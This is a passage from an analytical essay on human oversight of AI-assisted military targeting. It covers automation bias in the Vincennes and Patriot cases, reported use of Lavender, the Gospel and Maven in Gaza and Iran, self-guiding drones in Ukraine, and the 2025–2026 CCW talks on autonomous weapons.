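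Chance also affects which mistakes become famous. If the F/A-18 had been a few miles away, Patriot would have fired at a missile that did not exist and probably hit nothing, and few people outside the Army would have heard about it. In June 1988, a month before the Vincennes accident, another American warship challenged a British Airways flight landing in Dubai. The pilot turned as instructed and narrowly missed another civilian aircraft. Dubai protested and the American embassy apologised, but few people know of the incident. A collection of famous shootings will include few cases like this, in which a crew nearly caused a disaster without firing.

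Hindsight affects the witnesses as well as the people judging them. One crew member on the Vincennes remembered seeing the airliner at 7,800 feet around the time the missiles hit. According to the tapes, it passed that altitude about half a minute later, as it fell. Crew members on the USS Sides, a frigate 18 miles away, recalled recognising the aircraft as a civilian flight. They may well have done so, since they were not fighting gunboats and the aircraft was not heading for them. But they gave their accounts after learning what it was, and the officer they said they had told did not remember being told.

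Investigators could not recover from the tapes what Rogers and his closest advisers had done at their own consoles, so that part of the reconstruction is based on testimony.

Military officials investigating their own forces may also want to protect them. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* lists errors in Crowe's first public account, including his statements that the airliner had been diving, travelling at more than 500 miles an hour and flying outside its air corridor. Crowe later reviewed the inquiry that contradicted him and agreed that nobody on the ship was culpable. Another released copy of the Department of Defense's investigation includes a memorandum directing that an administrative censure be withdrawn. The Patriot director, by contrast, faced a reprimand for an accident that killed one person, so punishment does not reliably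 show how much control someone had.

Hawley's 1992 warning was a good prediction, and an Army investigator told him that it had "predicted everything that happened" in 2003. It should be treated with similar caution, though, because people remember warnings that come true more readily than those that do not. Tests of Patriot software upgrades provide stronger support. Hawley says similar mistakes still occurred in these tests, especially when events departed from the script. Testers know what every track is, so they could count the mistaken shots that crews stop as well as those they let through.

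## Reports of AI-assisted targeting in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

Outsiders have no recorded data from the AI systems that armies have used in Gaza and Iran. They must rely mostly on anonymous testimony, official statements and news reports about unpublished inquiries, whereas investigators of the Vincennes accident could compare the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes. The software used in Gaza and Iran was a decision-support system. Some drones in Ukraine are closer to autonomous weapons because they steer themselves in the last seconds of an attack.

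### Lavender and the 20-second check

The best-known account is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), published by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. It relied on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting in Gaza. They said that a system called Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The score depended on how closely a person resembled known members. A related system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), picks out buildings instead of people.

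According to the officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and found that it had marked 90% of them correctly. About two weeks into the war, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. At its peak, the system had marked some 37,000 people.

One officer, whom Abraham calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human". He checked only that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women members and a woman on the list probably meant a mistake.

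This check could not catch the most common errors. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. An officer listening for a male voice would miss all of these, even after two minutes, so officers needed different information more than extra time.

At 90% accuracy, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list would have been marked by mistake, but the officers did not say that the army attacked everyone on it. The error rate probably also changed. B. said that on days without enough targets the army accepted lower scores, and that when it defined Hamas membership more broadly, the system began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. Checking a sample at one threshold does not measure the list's accuracy at a lower one.

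The 20 seconds covered only part of the decision to bomb. B. said someone still had to examine the expected harm to civilians. But two of the officers said the army had settled much of that question in advance by allowing up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

### The Israeli military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. Their official statement, updated in October 2026, describes the Gospel as a tool that suggests objects for an analyst to investigate, and Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence (IDF, 2024). It says that an analyst must examine each suggestion independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander decides whether to strike. The IDF gave a similar description in response to a freedom-of-information request from the Association for Civil Rights in Israel (ACRI). According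 to ACRI's *Examining the use of "The Gospel" System*, the IDF said that a person examines the intelligence behind each recommendation and at least one other party reviews the decision.

These statements describe what the rules require, while the six officers described what they did, so both could be accurate if units ignored the procedure or if a very brief look counted as an examination. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

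The IDF told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", a denial that is harder to reconcile with other evidence. +972 had obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the commander of an army data science centre described a system that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. He did not name Lavender, and he stressed that people take the decisions. A recorded lecture by a serving officer is better evidence of what the software could do than an anonymous interview, but it does not show how carefully anyone checked the results.

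### Haste and the rules of engagement

The Washington Post published its own investigation 14 months into the war, using documents and interviews with more than a dozen people, many of them anonymous. They said vetting a recommendation took between three minutes and five hours. Before the war, two pieces of human intelligence had to support each Lavender prediction, but the army cut this to one when the fighting began. One soldier said poorly trained troops sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction. Another person said that at times the only requirement was that the target be male.

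In a footnote to their West Point study, Kahn and colleagues cite the Post's investigation for their view that early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. The Post's reporting supports their claim about commanders better than their claim about decision times. Three minutes is much longer than the 20 seconds B. said he spent, but the Post's sources also described attacks with no real check. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) later reported a 20-second review for "time constrained" targets, though that may have been a different step. Review times probably varied widely with the unit, the stage of the war and the target's rank. B. was describing how he handled junior men, and his practice may not have been typical.

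The threshold commanders set for identifying targets can matter as much as how carefully an officer reviews them. IEMed (2025) notes that a high threshold reduces the risk to civilians, while a low one could make a whole campaign effectively indiscriminate. The National reported that Israeli systems routinely ran at confidence levels as low as 80%. If that means 20 of every 100 targets are wrong, a reviewer who catches half of the errors still lets 10 through. The same number would get through at 90% if the reviewer caught none.

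Even a careful commander could be working from poor information. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four of the army's digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. A soldier told the Post that a tool estimated how many residents remained in an area by counting mobile phones. It showed a green light for a building if occupancy was 25% or less, and a commander could then decide whether to bomb. Suppose 4,000 people normally live in a district and the tool counts 1,000 phones. It would show a green light, but if each phone owner is there with one child who has no phone, 2,000 people remain, half the usual population.

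Much of the other coverage of Gaza adds less evidence than it appears to. +972 shared its interviews with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024), so both outlets' reports depend on the same six officers. Details also change when outlets summarise one another. Ynet, an Israeli news site, reported an allowance of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for every five targets, but Abraham's sources had said 15 or 20 for each target. Ynet also attributed to the Guardian a sentence from the IDF's defence of its conduct.

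The officers are understandably anonymous, because Israel makes it a crime to describe military technology without government approval. Those who talk to journalists anyway may be the ones with the strongest objections. B. is more credible in this respect, because he largely defended Lavender but still said he had added nothing to it.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The US military's Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines satellite and drone images, signals intelligence and other data on one map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how software marks possible targets with yellow boxes and people check the labels. A user can then compare the available weapons and order a strike in the same program. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war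 that relied on more than 2,000 staff.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Anonymous sources told the Washington Post that Maven, using Anthropic's language model Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets and ranked them by importance, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck by US forces in 38 days, about 340 a day.

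Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that AI could do in seconds what used to take hours or days, but that a human always made the final decision (both quoted in Harding, 2026, *AI at war in Iran*). This official assurance about who decides came with no figures on how long those people take or how often they refuse. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor (2026) how Maven had performed.

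On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed at least 123 children, and estimates of the total dead range from about 150 to 175. The site had once been part of a military base. In March, anonymous US officials told the New York Times that the cause was probably human error rather than new technology. But Klare describes a preliminary military assessment which found that intelligence maps did not show the school, and that the site had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision.

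Bloomberg reported in September on an internal Pentagon review, which was still unpublished in late October. Erfan (2026) summarises the review's findings in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, but the headline overstates them. Officials involved in the review listed over-reliance on AI alongside flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts.

凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, gives more detail. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. US intelligence analysts noticed the changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military database. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying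 data or for finding flaws in it.

If this is right, some staff made an omission error, because they took the lack of a warning to mean the intelligence was sound. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), so approving it would have been a commission error too. The accounts from March and September are compatible. Some people failed to update the database, and others relied on software to notice that it was out of date. Time pressure is a weaker explanation, because the military had listed the site for years and may have had ample time to check it before the war.

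Decisions by senior officials may have contributed. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration lowered the level of authorisation needed for lethal force, broadened the categories of target, and in 2025 ended a programme that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. Zhang (2026) reports in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one by July 2026.

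The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has since tightened its procedures and made more use of AI to verify intelligence. These changes could catch another outdated map, but the added AI checks could also give staff another reason to assume that the software would have warned them of a problem.

### Drones that finish the attack by themselves

Both sides in Ukraine use AI to process data and select targets, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). Ukrainian systems such as Delta and Kropyva combine information from battlefield sensors and make recommendations, much as Maven does. With drones that have last-phase guidance, the pilot picks out a vehicle on a video feed and the software locks on to it. The drone then steers itself over the last stretch, so it can hit the vehicle even if jamming cuts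 the radio link.

Self-guidance is most useful when the drone loses its link to the pilot, but the pilot can then no longer call off the attack. Suppose such a drone locks on to a vehicle from 500 metres away and flies at 100 kilometres an hour, so that it will arrive in 18 seconds. While the link works, the pilot can watch the drone's video and turn it away if, say, a child climbs out of the vehicle. If jamming cuts the link after five seconds, the pilot can neither see nor stop what happens in the remaining 13.

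A drone like this does not fully meet the definition of an autonomous weapon, because the pilot selected the vehicle. But if the software loses the vehicle behind a tree and locks on to a similar one, the drone has in effect selected a new target, and a pilot without video would not know.

There is little public evidence on how pilots use these drones. Ukrainian drone companies told Military Times that they always leave the final decision to strike to a person. They have a commercial interest in saying so, although one developer said a person is needed because automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets, as the rest are camouflaged. Better software would weaken that reason. The companies' claim is also ambiguous, because a "final decision" could mean choosing a vehicle before the software locks on, with no chance to stop the attack afterwards. Recorded video could show how often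 pilots break off an attack after locking on, but no such figures seem to be public.

### Bias, orders or volume

An officer who approves a target in 20 seconds may be showing automation bias. Alternatively, commanders may have ordered quick approvals or demanded a certain number of targets, or targets may be arriving faster than staff can examine them. Abraham's article contains testimony for all of these explanations.

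B. described something like automation bias when he said that officers checked more thoroughly at first and stopped once they found that Lavender was usually right. He also trusted a statistical system more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Some of that trust was reasonable, given the results of the army's own sample. Accepting a 10% error rate for attacks on family homes was harder to justify, and the army made that choice when it authorised the lists.

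There is more testimony about orders. The officers said the army essentially asked them to treat Lavender's classification as an order, and B. said superiors shouted at them to bring more targets. An officer under such orders might approve a target within seconds while doubting the machine. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, told The National (2024) that if things were going wrong, it was because people had "the wrong rules". But he had no inside knowledge of the Israeli systems and was warning against hasty conclusions.

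Another officer quoted by Abraham blamed the number of targets, saying that in war there is no time to investigate every one. B.'s figures fit this explanation poorly, because 60 targets at 20 seconds each take 20 minutes. He could have spent longer on each target unless other work filled his shift.

The Post's figures also suggest that volume alone does not explain the 20-second reviews. It reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock early in the war. If each worked eight hours a day, they had 2,400 working hours a day. The IDF said the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets by 2 November 2023, or roughly 450 a day. That would leave over five hours per target. The real figure was surely much lower, since many of the soldiers had other jobs and Lavender's targets may have been additional. But volume alone would force officers down to 20 seconds only if the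 real figure were nearly a thousand times lower.

Orders seem to best explain the quickest approvals in Gaza, but the evidence comes from a handful of officers, who had a motive to emphasise their superiors' role. The reported mistakes before the Minab strike look more like automation bias, probably made worse by a shortage of staff to check the intelligence.

### Records that would tell them apart

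Armies could test these explanations with their own logs if they recorded where each recommendation came from, how long the review took, how many others were waiting and what the officer decided. The explanations predict different patterns:

| | Automation bias | Orders and quotas | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review times | Short for AI targets even on quiet days | Change when the rules change | Get shorter as the queue grows |
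| Rejection rates | Lower for AI targets than for equally doubtful human ones | Fall when commanders demand more targets | Fall as the queue grows, whatever the source |
| Missed errors | More common in AI targets | Mostly of kinds that the required check cannot reveal | More common on busy days |

The causes can also reinforce one another, since a demand for more targets lengthens the queue. An army could isolate automation bias by hiding the source of recommendations from a random half of its analysts. If the analysts who knew a target came from an AI approved more bad targets than the other half did, they would be trusting the machine too much.

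The Post's sources said that Israeli analysts could click through to the information behind a prediction, but that reports to senior commanders did not distinguish between findings from algorithms and findings from people. If so, some commanders may not have known which targets came from AI, and could not have shown the extra wariness that participants in the Israeli experiments showed towards AI targets.

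The rate at which officers reject recommendations is informative once the recommendations' error rate is known. If 10 recommendations in 100 are wrong and officers reject only four, they have approved at least six wrong ones, even if every rejection was correct. If an army published both rates, outsiders could calculate this minimum without learning anything about individual targets.

Errors are hard to count after an attack, because the evidence may be under rubble and the army may record the dead as militants. It would be better for a second team, with no time limit, to review a random sample of approved targets before the attacks. The army's reported check of several hundred Lavender targets suggests that this is practical. That check measured the machine's accuracy, but checking targets after approval would show how many errors the reviewers had missed.

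### Too many lawful targets

Shereshevsky and Shany worry less about deference to software than about the number of lawful targets, a danger that better review would not remove. They note that international humanitarian law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them. Armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they lacked the capacity to strike more. If software can supply targets almost without limit, they argue, an army can destroy far more without breaking any rule, even if its officers judge every target correctly.

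Reporting from Gaza supports part of this argument. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli army, said analysts used to find 50 new targets a year in Gaza and the machine produced 100 a day, about 730 times as many. The Post's sources said that Israel's list of targets ran low early in the war and that the Gospel let the bombing continue uninterrupted. Without the system, a shortage of targets would therefore have slowed the campaign.

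Doing without AI might not have slowed the destruction for long. Shereshevsky asks whether armies in a bitter urban war would cause much less destruction without such software. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* compares the damage in Gaza to that of the Blitz and Vietnam, where the armies had no AI. An officer cited by Abraham also described bombing evacuated high-rises merely for "deterrence", which does not require software that identifies militants.

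Supporters of the technology predict the opposite. Blaise Misztal, of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, told the Post that the faster Israel finds and destroys enemy capabilities, the shorter a war will be and the fewer people will die. That is possible, but the war in Gaza had by then lasted more than a year.

The argument also sets aside mistaken targets, which Shereshevsky acknowledges as a separate concern, but the number of mistakes grows with the number of targets. At an error rate of 10%, a list of 50 targets contains five mistakes, while a year's output at Kohavi's rate contains 3,650. Whether officers catch those mistakes matters more as the list grows.

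Shereshevsky and Shany discuss one remedy, which is to presume that a strike assisted by such software is illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. B.'s testimony suggests that a numerical limit can restrain attacks. He said that when the army cut the allowance for a junior militant from 15 civilian deaths to five, attacks became very difficult because the target's whole family was often at home. The army later raised the number again. A legal limit would be harder to change, but Shereshevsky concedes that it could encourage the other side to place more fighters among civilians.

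## How the findings are used in treaty talks and by humanitarian organisations

Some of the research on trust and supervision reached diplomats in Geneva through short guides and reports by campaigners and research institutes. The CCW expert group later added a clause on automation bias to its rolling text. These documents often take findings about people who receive advice and apply them to people who supervise a weapon, and law or simple logic would support some of the conclusions better than the experiments do.

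### Sharkey's five levels

Sharkey wrote his guidelines for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control as a primer for countries in the CCW. He starts from the distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow deliberation. When people think fast, he writes, they suppress doubt, invent intentions, favour what they already believe and ignore missing evidence. A soldier who sees a man firing a rifle may take him for a fighter, even though looking around would show that he is shooting at a wolf among his goats.

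Sharkey then sorts weapons into five levels of human control, with his own numbering instead of the ten-level scale that Cummings used:

| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person studies the target and starts the attack | Ideal |
| 2 | The computer suggests several targets and a person chooses | Possibly acceptable, with time to deliberate |
| 3 | The computer picks a target and a person approves | Unacceptable |
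| 4 | The computer picks a target and attacks unless a person vetoes it in time | Unacceptable |
| 5 | The weapon selects and attacks targets by itself | Unacceptable |

Sharkey rejects both level 3, where a human is in the loop, and level 4, where a human is on the loop. He therefore accepts systems in which a human chooses the target, but not those in which a human only approves it.

Most of the works he cites are not about weapons. They include a study of how people learn to use computers, a 1979 experiment on how people with firm opinions read mixed evidence, and Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. His evidence against level 3 is the Tomahawk experiment, but it fits better with his warning that, at level 2, people may simply take the top-ranked target on a list.

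He cites the two Patriot shootings of 2003 as evidence against the veto, but a lack of time to veto does not clearly explain either of them.

His account of fast thinking also fits people who pick targets without a computer's suggestion. The crew of the Vincennes themselves identified the airliner as a fighter, and their captain decided to fire less than four minutes after first hearing of a possible threat. The psychology supports giving people more time at every level of control.

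### Does the evidence favour approval over a veto?

Only a few simulator experiments have compared weapons that need a person's approval to attack with weapons that attack unless a person vetoes the attack. Their results do not clearly support treating the two differently, and nobody has shown that requiring approval makes people judge targets better.

There is still a good argument for requiring approval, because the weapon then does not attack if the operator does nothing. Suppose a weapon selects 1,000 targets, 20 of them wrongly. The operator is distracted for a random fifth of the targets, and otherwise catches half of the errors without rejecting any correct targets. Under either arrangement, eight mistaken attacks go ahead while the operator is paying attention. With a veto, another four go ahead during the distractions, for a total of 12. Requiring approval prevents those four, but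 it also prevents 196 attacks on correct targets.

Whether that is a good trade depends on the targets. An army can usually attack buildings later, but failing to intercept 196 missiles about to hit a ship would be catastrophic. Anyone proposing a general rule against vetoes would have to explain what the crew of such a ship should do, and Sharkey's guidelines do not make an exception for this case.

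Sharkey also has a legal argument against the veto, which is stronger than his behavioural one and doesn't depend on experiments. Under international humanitarian law, an attacker who is in doubt about whether a person is a civilian must presume that they are. A weapon that fires unless somebody objects in effect reverses this presumption, because it will fire if the supervisor is unsure and does nothing.

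### Control before the attack and control during it

In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) reported on a joint project of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the Red Cross. In their view, the core problem is that the person who activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, where or when, because the weapon responds to its surroundings.

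Boulanin and colleagues propose combining three kinds of control. An army can limit the weapon itself, for instance what it can target, where it can operate and for how long. It can control the environment by using the weapon only where there are no civilians or by keeping them out during the operation. It can also have someone supervise the weapon and step in if necessary. On supervision, they list the main recommendations for designing interfaces from the technical literature on how people work with robots.

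The research on supervision supports combining the three, because the limits on the weapon and its surroundings still apply when the supervisor is distracted. But those limits depend on the people who set them. Before the Minab strike, some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. A planner who made the same assumption when marking an area as free of civilians could send an autonomous weapon into a village, and a supervisor watching the same data might not notice the mistake. Earlier control therefore shifts some of the over-reliance from supervisors to planners, who at least have more time to check.

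Puscas, in her study for the UN's disarmament research institute, concentrates on the screen and controls that operators use to monitor a weapon and to stop it if it goes wrong or if conditions change after planning. She draws on interviews with human-factors specialists and on experience with automated cars. She argues that an interface gives operators control only if they can achieve their goals with it and have adequate training. She lists both too much and too little trust as risks, and wants training to help operators calibrate their trust. Operators would need extra training for systems that keep learning after an army introduces them, since their understanding of what the system does may go out of date.

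Puscas acknowledges that most of the available research concerns automation, meaning predictable systems that follow fixed rules, because that field is much older. She argues that users often cannot tell automated systems from autonomous ones and face similar problems with both. That seems right for boredom and inattention. The comparison with cars is weaker in other ways, because a driver can look through the windscreen and has a strong personal interest in avoiding a crash, while the supervisor of a remote weapon may see only what the interface shows and be in no danger.

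### The Red Cross's case for limits

In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026), the ICRC accepted the group's draft as a basis for a treaty but asked for two additions. One would ban autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", a phrase close to the definition of a mine in the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The other would allow the remaining autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars.

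The ICRC gives legal and practical reasons for banning autonomous weapons that target people. The law protects wounded or surrendering soldiers from attack, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon would not pose a significant risk of attacking them. Police forces, armed groups and criminals might also acquire these weapons, and human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort.

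The limit on objects is based on how likely a target is to change its status. A tank remains a military object. A civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be lawful to attack then, but it may be carrying commuters by the afternoon. A weapon that recognises the bus has no information about this change unless someone supplies it.

None of these reasons comes from behavioural research, and the ICRC's paper cites no such research. Still, the argument about surrender depends partly on the assumption that a supervisor could not be relied on to notice that a soldier had raised their hands and stop the weapon in time. Research on attention gives good reason to believe this, especially when the supervisor is watching several weapons, but no experiment seems to have tested it.

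The ICRC has also called since 2021 for limits on how long autonomous weapons operate, over what area and on what scale. The legal reason is that a commander has to be reasonably certain of an attack's effects, and the commander's knowledge of an area goes out of date. Research on vigilance suggests a separate reason for time limits, since people cannot watch a quiet display attentively for long. The two reasons can lead to different rules. Replacing the supervisor every 30 minutes during a six-hour search might keep the supervisors alert, but a family could still have moved into the area since the commander approved the mission.

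### Automation bias in the rolling text

In the December 2025 version of the rolling text, the GGE on LAWS provisionally agreed that states should "implement measures to prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The group did not define the term or suggest any measures. A separate clause covers unintended bias, including bias in data sets.

Article 36 (2025) told the group that the two kinds of bias were completely different issues, and that automation bias could leave people making decisions in name only. The difference matters because an army that removes errors from its data gets a more accurate machine, which its operators may then check less. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots likewise told the group that automation bias threatens meaningful human control.

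According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the chair's revisions also changed the wording on bias from "detect, correct or mitigate" to "prevent and mitigate". The new wording omits detection, but an army cannot tell whether its measures against automation bias work unless it tries to detect that bias, for example by planting errors in exercises and counting how many its crews catch.

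The December text is more detailed on human control. It states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" for autonomous weapons to comply with the law. States should ensure, among other things, that:

- a person assesses the legal obligations, with attention to the weapon's effects
- those responsible can anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting target types, duration, area and the number of attacks
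- the weapon cannot significantly change its mission without human intervention
- someone can deactivate it in a timely manner, or it can disable or destroy itself
- the weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects

States should also provide understandable interfaces, and train people in what the weapon can and cannot do.

Most of these measures concern the weapon and the orders given before an attack. The deactivation measure comes closest to a veto, but it requires only that the weapon can be switched off. A weapon could meet this requirement even if its supervisor rarely knew when to switch it off. In the drone simulator, operators lost far more time by failing to notice that a drone needed them than by waiting to deal with it.

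The term "context-appropriate" also leaves open how much supervision a weapon needs. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair asked delegations whether control could be indirect in some situations, for instance if people exercised it before the weapon selected a target. If so, a state could comply without a supervisor. That might be reasonable for a weapon defending a ship far out at sea, but the text contains no method for deciding this.

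### What delegates cut in September 2026

The group adopted its final report after a last week of talks in which a few states insisted on large changes. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists the removed text, including references to the design and development of weapons, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It does not list the automation-bias clause among the removals.

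*‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), in the South Korean magazine 한겨레21, compares the report with the June draft. Delegates had also removed the limit on how many attacks a weapon could make by itself, and a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects people could not anticipate and limit as the law requires. The ICRC had urged them in August to keep that ban.

Israel argued that the law requires attackers to make a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm, using the information they have, but does not require them to foresee a weapon's effects, because surprises are common in war. The United States called the ban redundant because another clause already required lawful use. Austria replied that the provision had long been in the text and that nobody had objected to it before.

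A commander needs some idea of what a weapon will do in order to assess the expected harm, even though Israel is right that commanders cannot foresee everything. For example, an officer who cannot predict whether a weapon will attack lorries as well as tanks has no sound basis for deciding whether to send it down a road that civilians use.

States had a similar argument over predictability. Türkiye said that absolute predictability was unrealistic for systems that learn, and Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for it. Russia, India and Israel complained that terms such as explainability and traceability were unclear. A University of Nottingham representative then offered definitions. Traceability, for example, would mean recording and preserving a weapon's inputs, outputs and actions so that people could reconstruct them.

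This loss matters especially for behavioural research. Without such records, an inquiry may be unable to establish what a supervisor saw before an attack, or how long they had to stop it. Armies can keep logs without a treaty, but outsiders will have less reason to expect that they do.

The final report also changed the definition of an autonomous weapon. The December text described a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and technology, while the adopted version requires only that the components operate together. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari points out that this could cover a loose network of sensors and software whose components change from one attack to the next. Software that normally advises analysts might then count as part of an autonomous weapon if the network could also send the software's output directly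 to a launcher. Software that only gives people a list, as Lavender reportedly did, would still fall outside the definition, and so would most of the settings where researchers have measured automation bias.

States also interpret the clause on control differently. According to an automatically generated United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase "control and human judgment" sets no standard beyond existing law and does not require constant direct control of a weapon. A state that takes this view could accept the text without changing how it trains or equips its crews.

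### The November 2026 Review Conference

By September, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules. Human Rights Watch reported that these included 70 of the convention's voting members, a majority. But the convention works by consensus, so a majority was not enough at its Seventh Review Conference in November.

In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Magnus Løvold (2026), who works for Lex International and favours a treaty, describes how the proposal was weakened. The original plan was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. At about two in the morning on the last day, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

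The expert group now has a mandate to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. According to the legal news service Jurist, states will decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after the drafting is finished. The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both reactions are understandable, because the group has a clearer task than before but any member can still prevent the result from becoming law.

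Campaigners counted more support during the conference, as reported in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist, however, describes the 98 states as either supporting such an instrument or being open to negotiating one.

Within two years, researchers could run an experiment directly comparing soldiers who approve attacks with soldiers who can only veto them, which the talks have lacked. The mandate does not depend on this experiment, but a few interested governments could pay for it.

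### The case for a ban

Campaigners who talk of banning killer robots usually want to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Human Rights Watch has asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those that inherently lack meaningful human control. Sharkey's levels of human control would rule out much more, including many air defences that navies already use.

The best behavioural argument for a ban is that no known remedy makes human supervision reliable. People check a system better after training that includes deliberate failures, but they still miss some errors. Armies also tend to relax their precautions once a system seems to work, as the US Army did when it cut Patriot training after the 1991 Gulf War. A rule about weapons is also easier to enforce than one about how attentively people supervise them, because an investigator can more easily establish that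 a weapon attacked a person than how carefully its supervisor was watching.

However, campaigners draw much of their evidence on automation bias from decision-support systems, which would remain legal under a ban on autonomous weapons. Such a ban would not have stopped an Israeli officer from approving a target in 20 seconds. Supporters of a ban also say less about the soldiers who would shoot instead. In the Australian experiment, trainee officers usually shot the person holding a camera in the cabin clips. A machine might do worse, particularly at recognising surrender, but a fair comparison needs error rates for both soldiers and machines.

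### The case for a two-tier treaty

*CCW MSP 2025 WP.5* (2025), a joint paper by states that want to move to negotiations, describes the approach as prohibiting some autonomous weapons and restricting the design and use of others. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that in September 2025, 42 countries were already willing to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text.

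This approach makes the best use of the research. It would prohibit weapons that nobody could use lawfully. It would require both preset limits and supervision for other weapons, so that one operator's lapse need not cause a disaster. It also leaves room for automatic missile defences, because asking permission to fire can be more dangerous than firing automatically.

Its weakness is that the restrictions are not tied to any measure of performance. An army that gives supervisors three seconds to stop an attack and one that gives them three minutes could both call their control appropriate to the context. The research cannot set one minimum time for every case, but it does offer tests. States could agree, for instance, to test crews in realistic exercises before using a weapon near civilians, and to measure what share of mistaken attacks each crew stops.

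### The case for existing law and good practice

Russia and the United States, among others, oppose new binding rules. According to another United Nations transcript, Russia's delegate said that human control was important but that each state should choose its form. He saw no convincing case for further restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. The United States favours voluntary norms.

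The strongest version of this position is based on outcomes. The law already forbids attacks on civilians, whoever or whatever selects the target, and requiring human intervention does not always save lives. For example, the rule that Patriot units had to ask permission to fire might have led to deaths in 2003. How well people supervise a machine also depends on the task, their training and the machine's reliability, so a detailed treaty rule might suit one weapon but do harm if applied to another.

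The same findings also give reason to doubt that armies will maintain effective human control on their own. The US Army made Patriot's automatic mode the default despite Hawley's warning. In Gaza, according to the officers who spoke to +972 Magazine, commanders relaxed the checks on Lavender's targets within weeks. Russia's delegate offered no evidence in the session that autonomous weapons reduce harm. A state that cites human control as its safeguard should be able to show how often that control prevents a mistake.

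### Why the texts leave out algorithm aversion

The December rolling text contains nothing about people trusting a machine too little, although Puscas had listed this as a risk in 2022. A reasonable explanation is that diplomats writing rules to protect civilians worry more about an officer accepting a wrong target, which can kill innocent people, than about an officer rejecting a correct one, which loses the army an opportunity.

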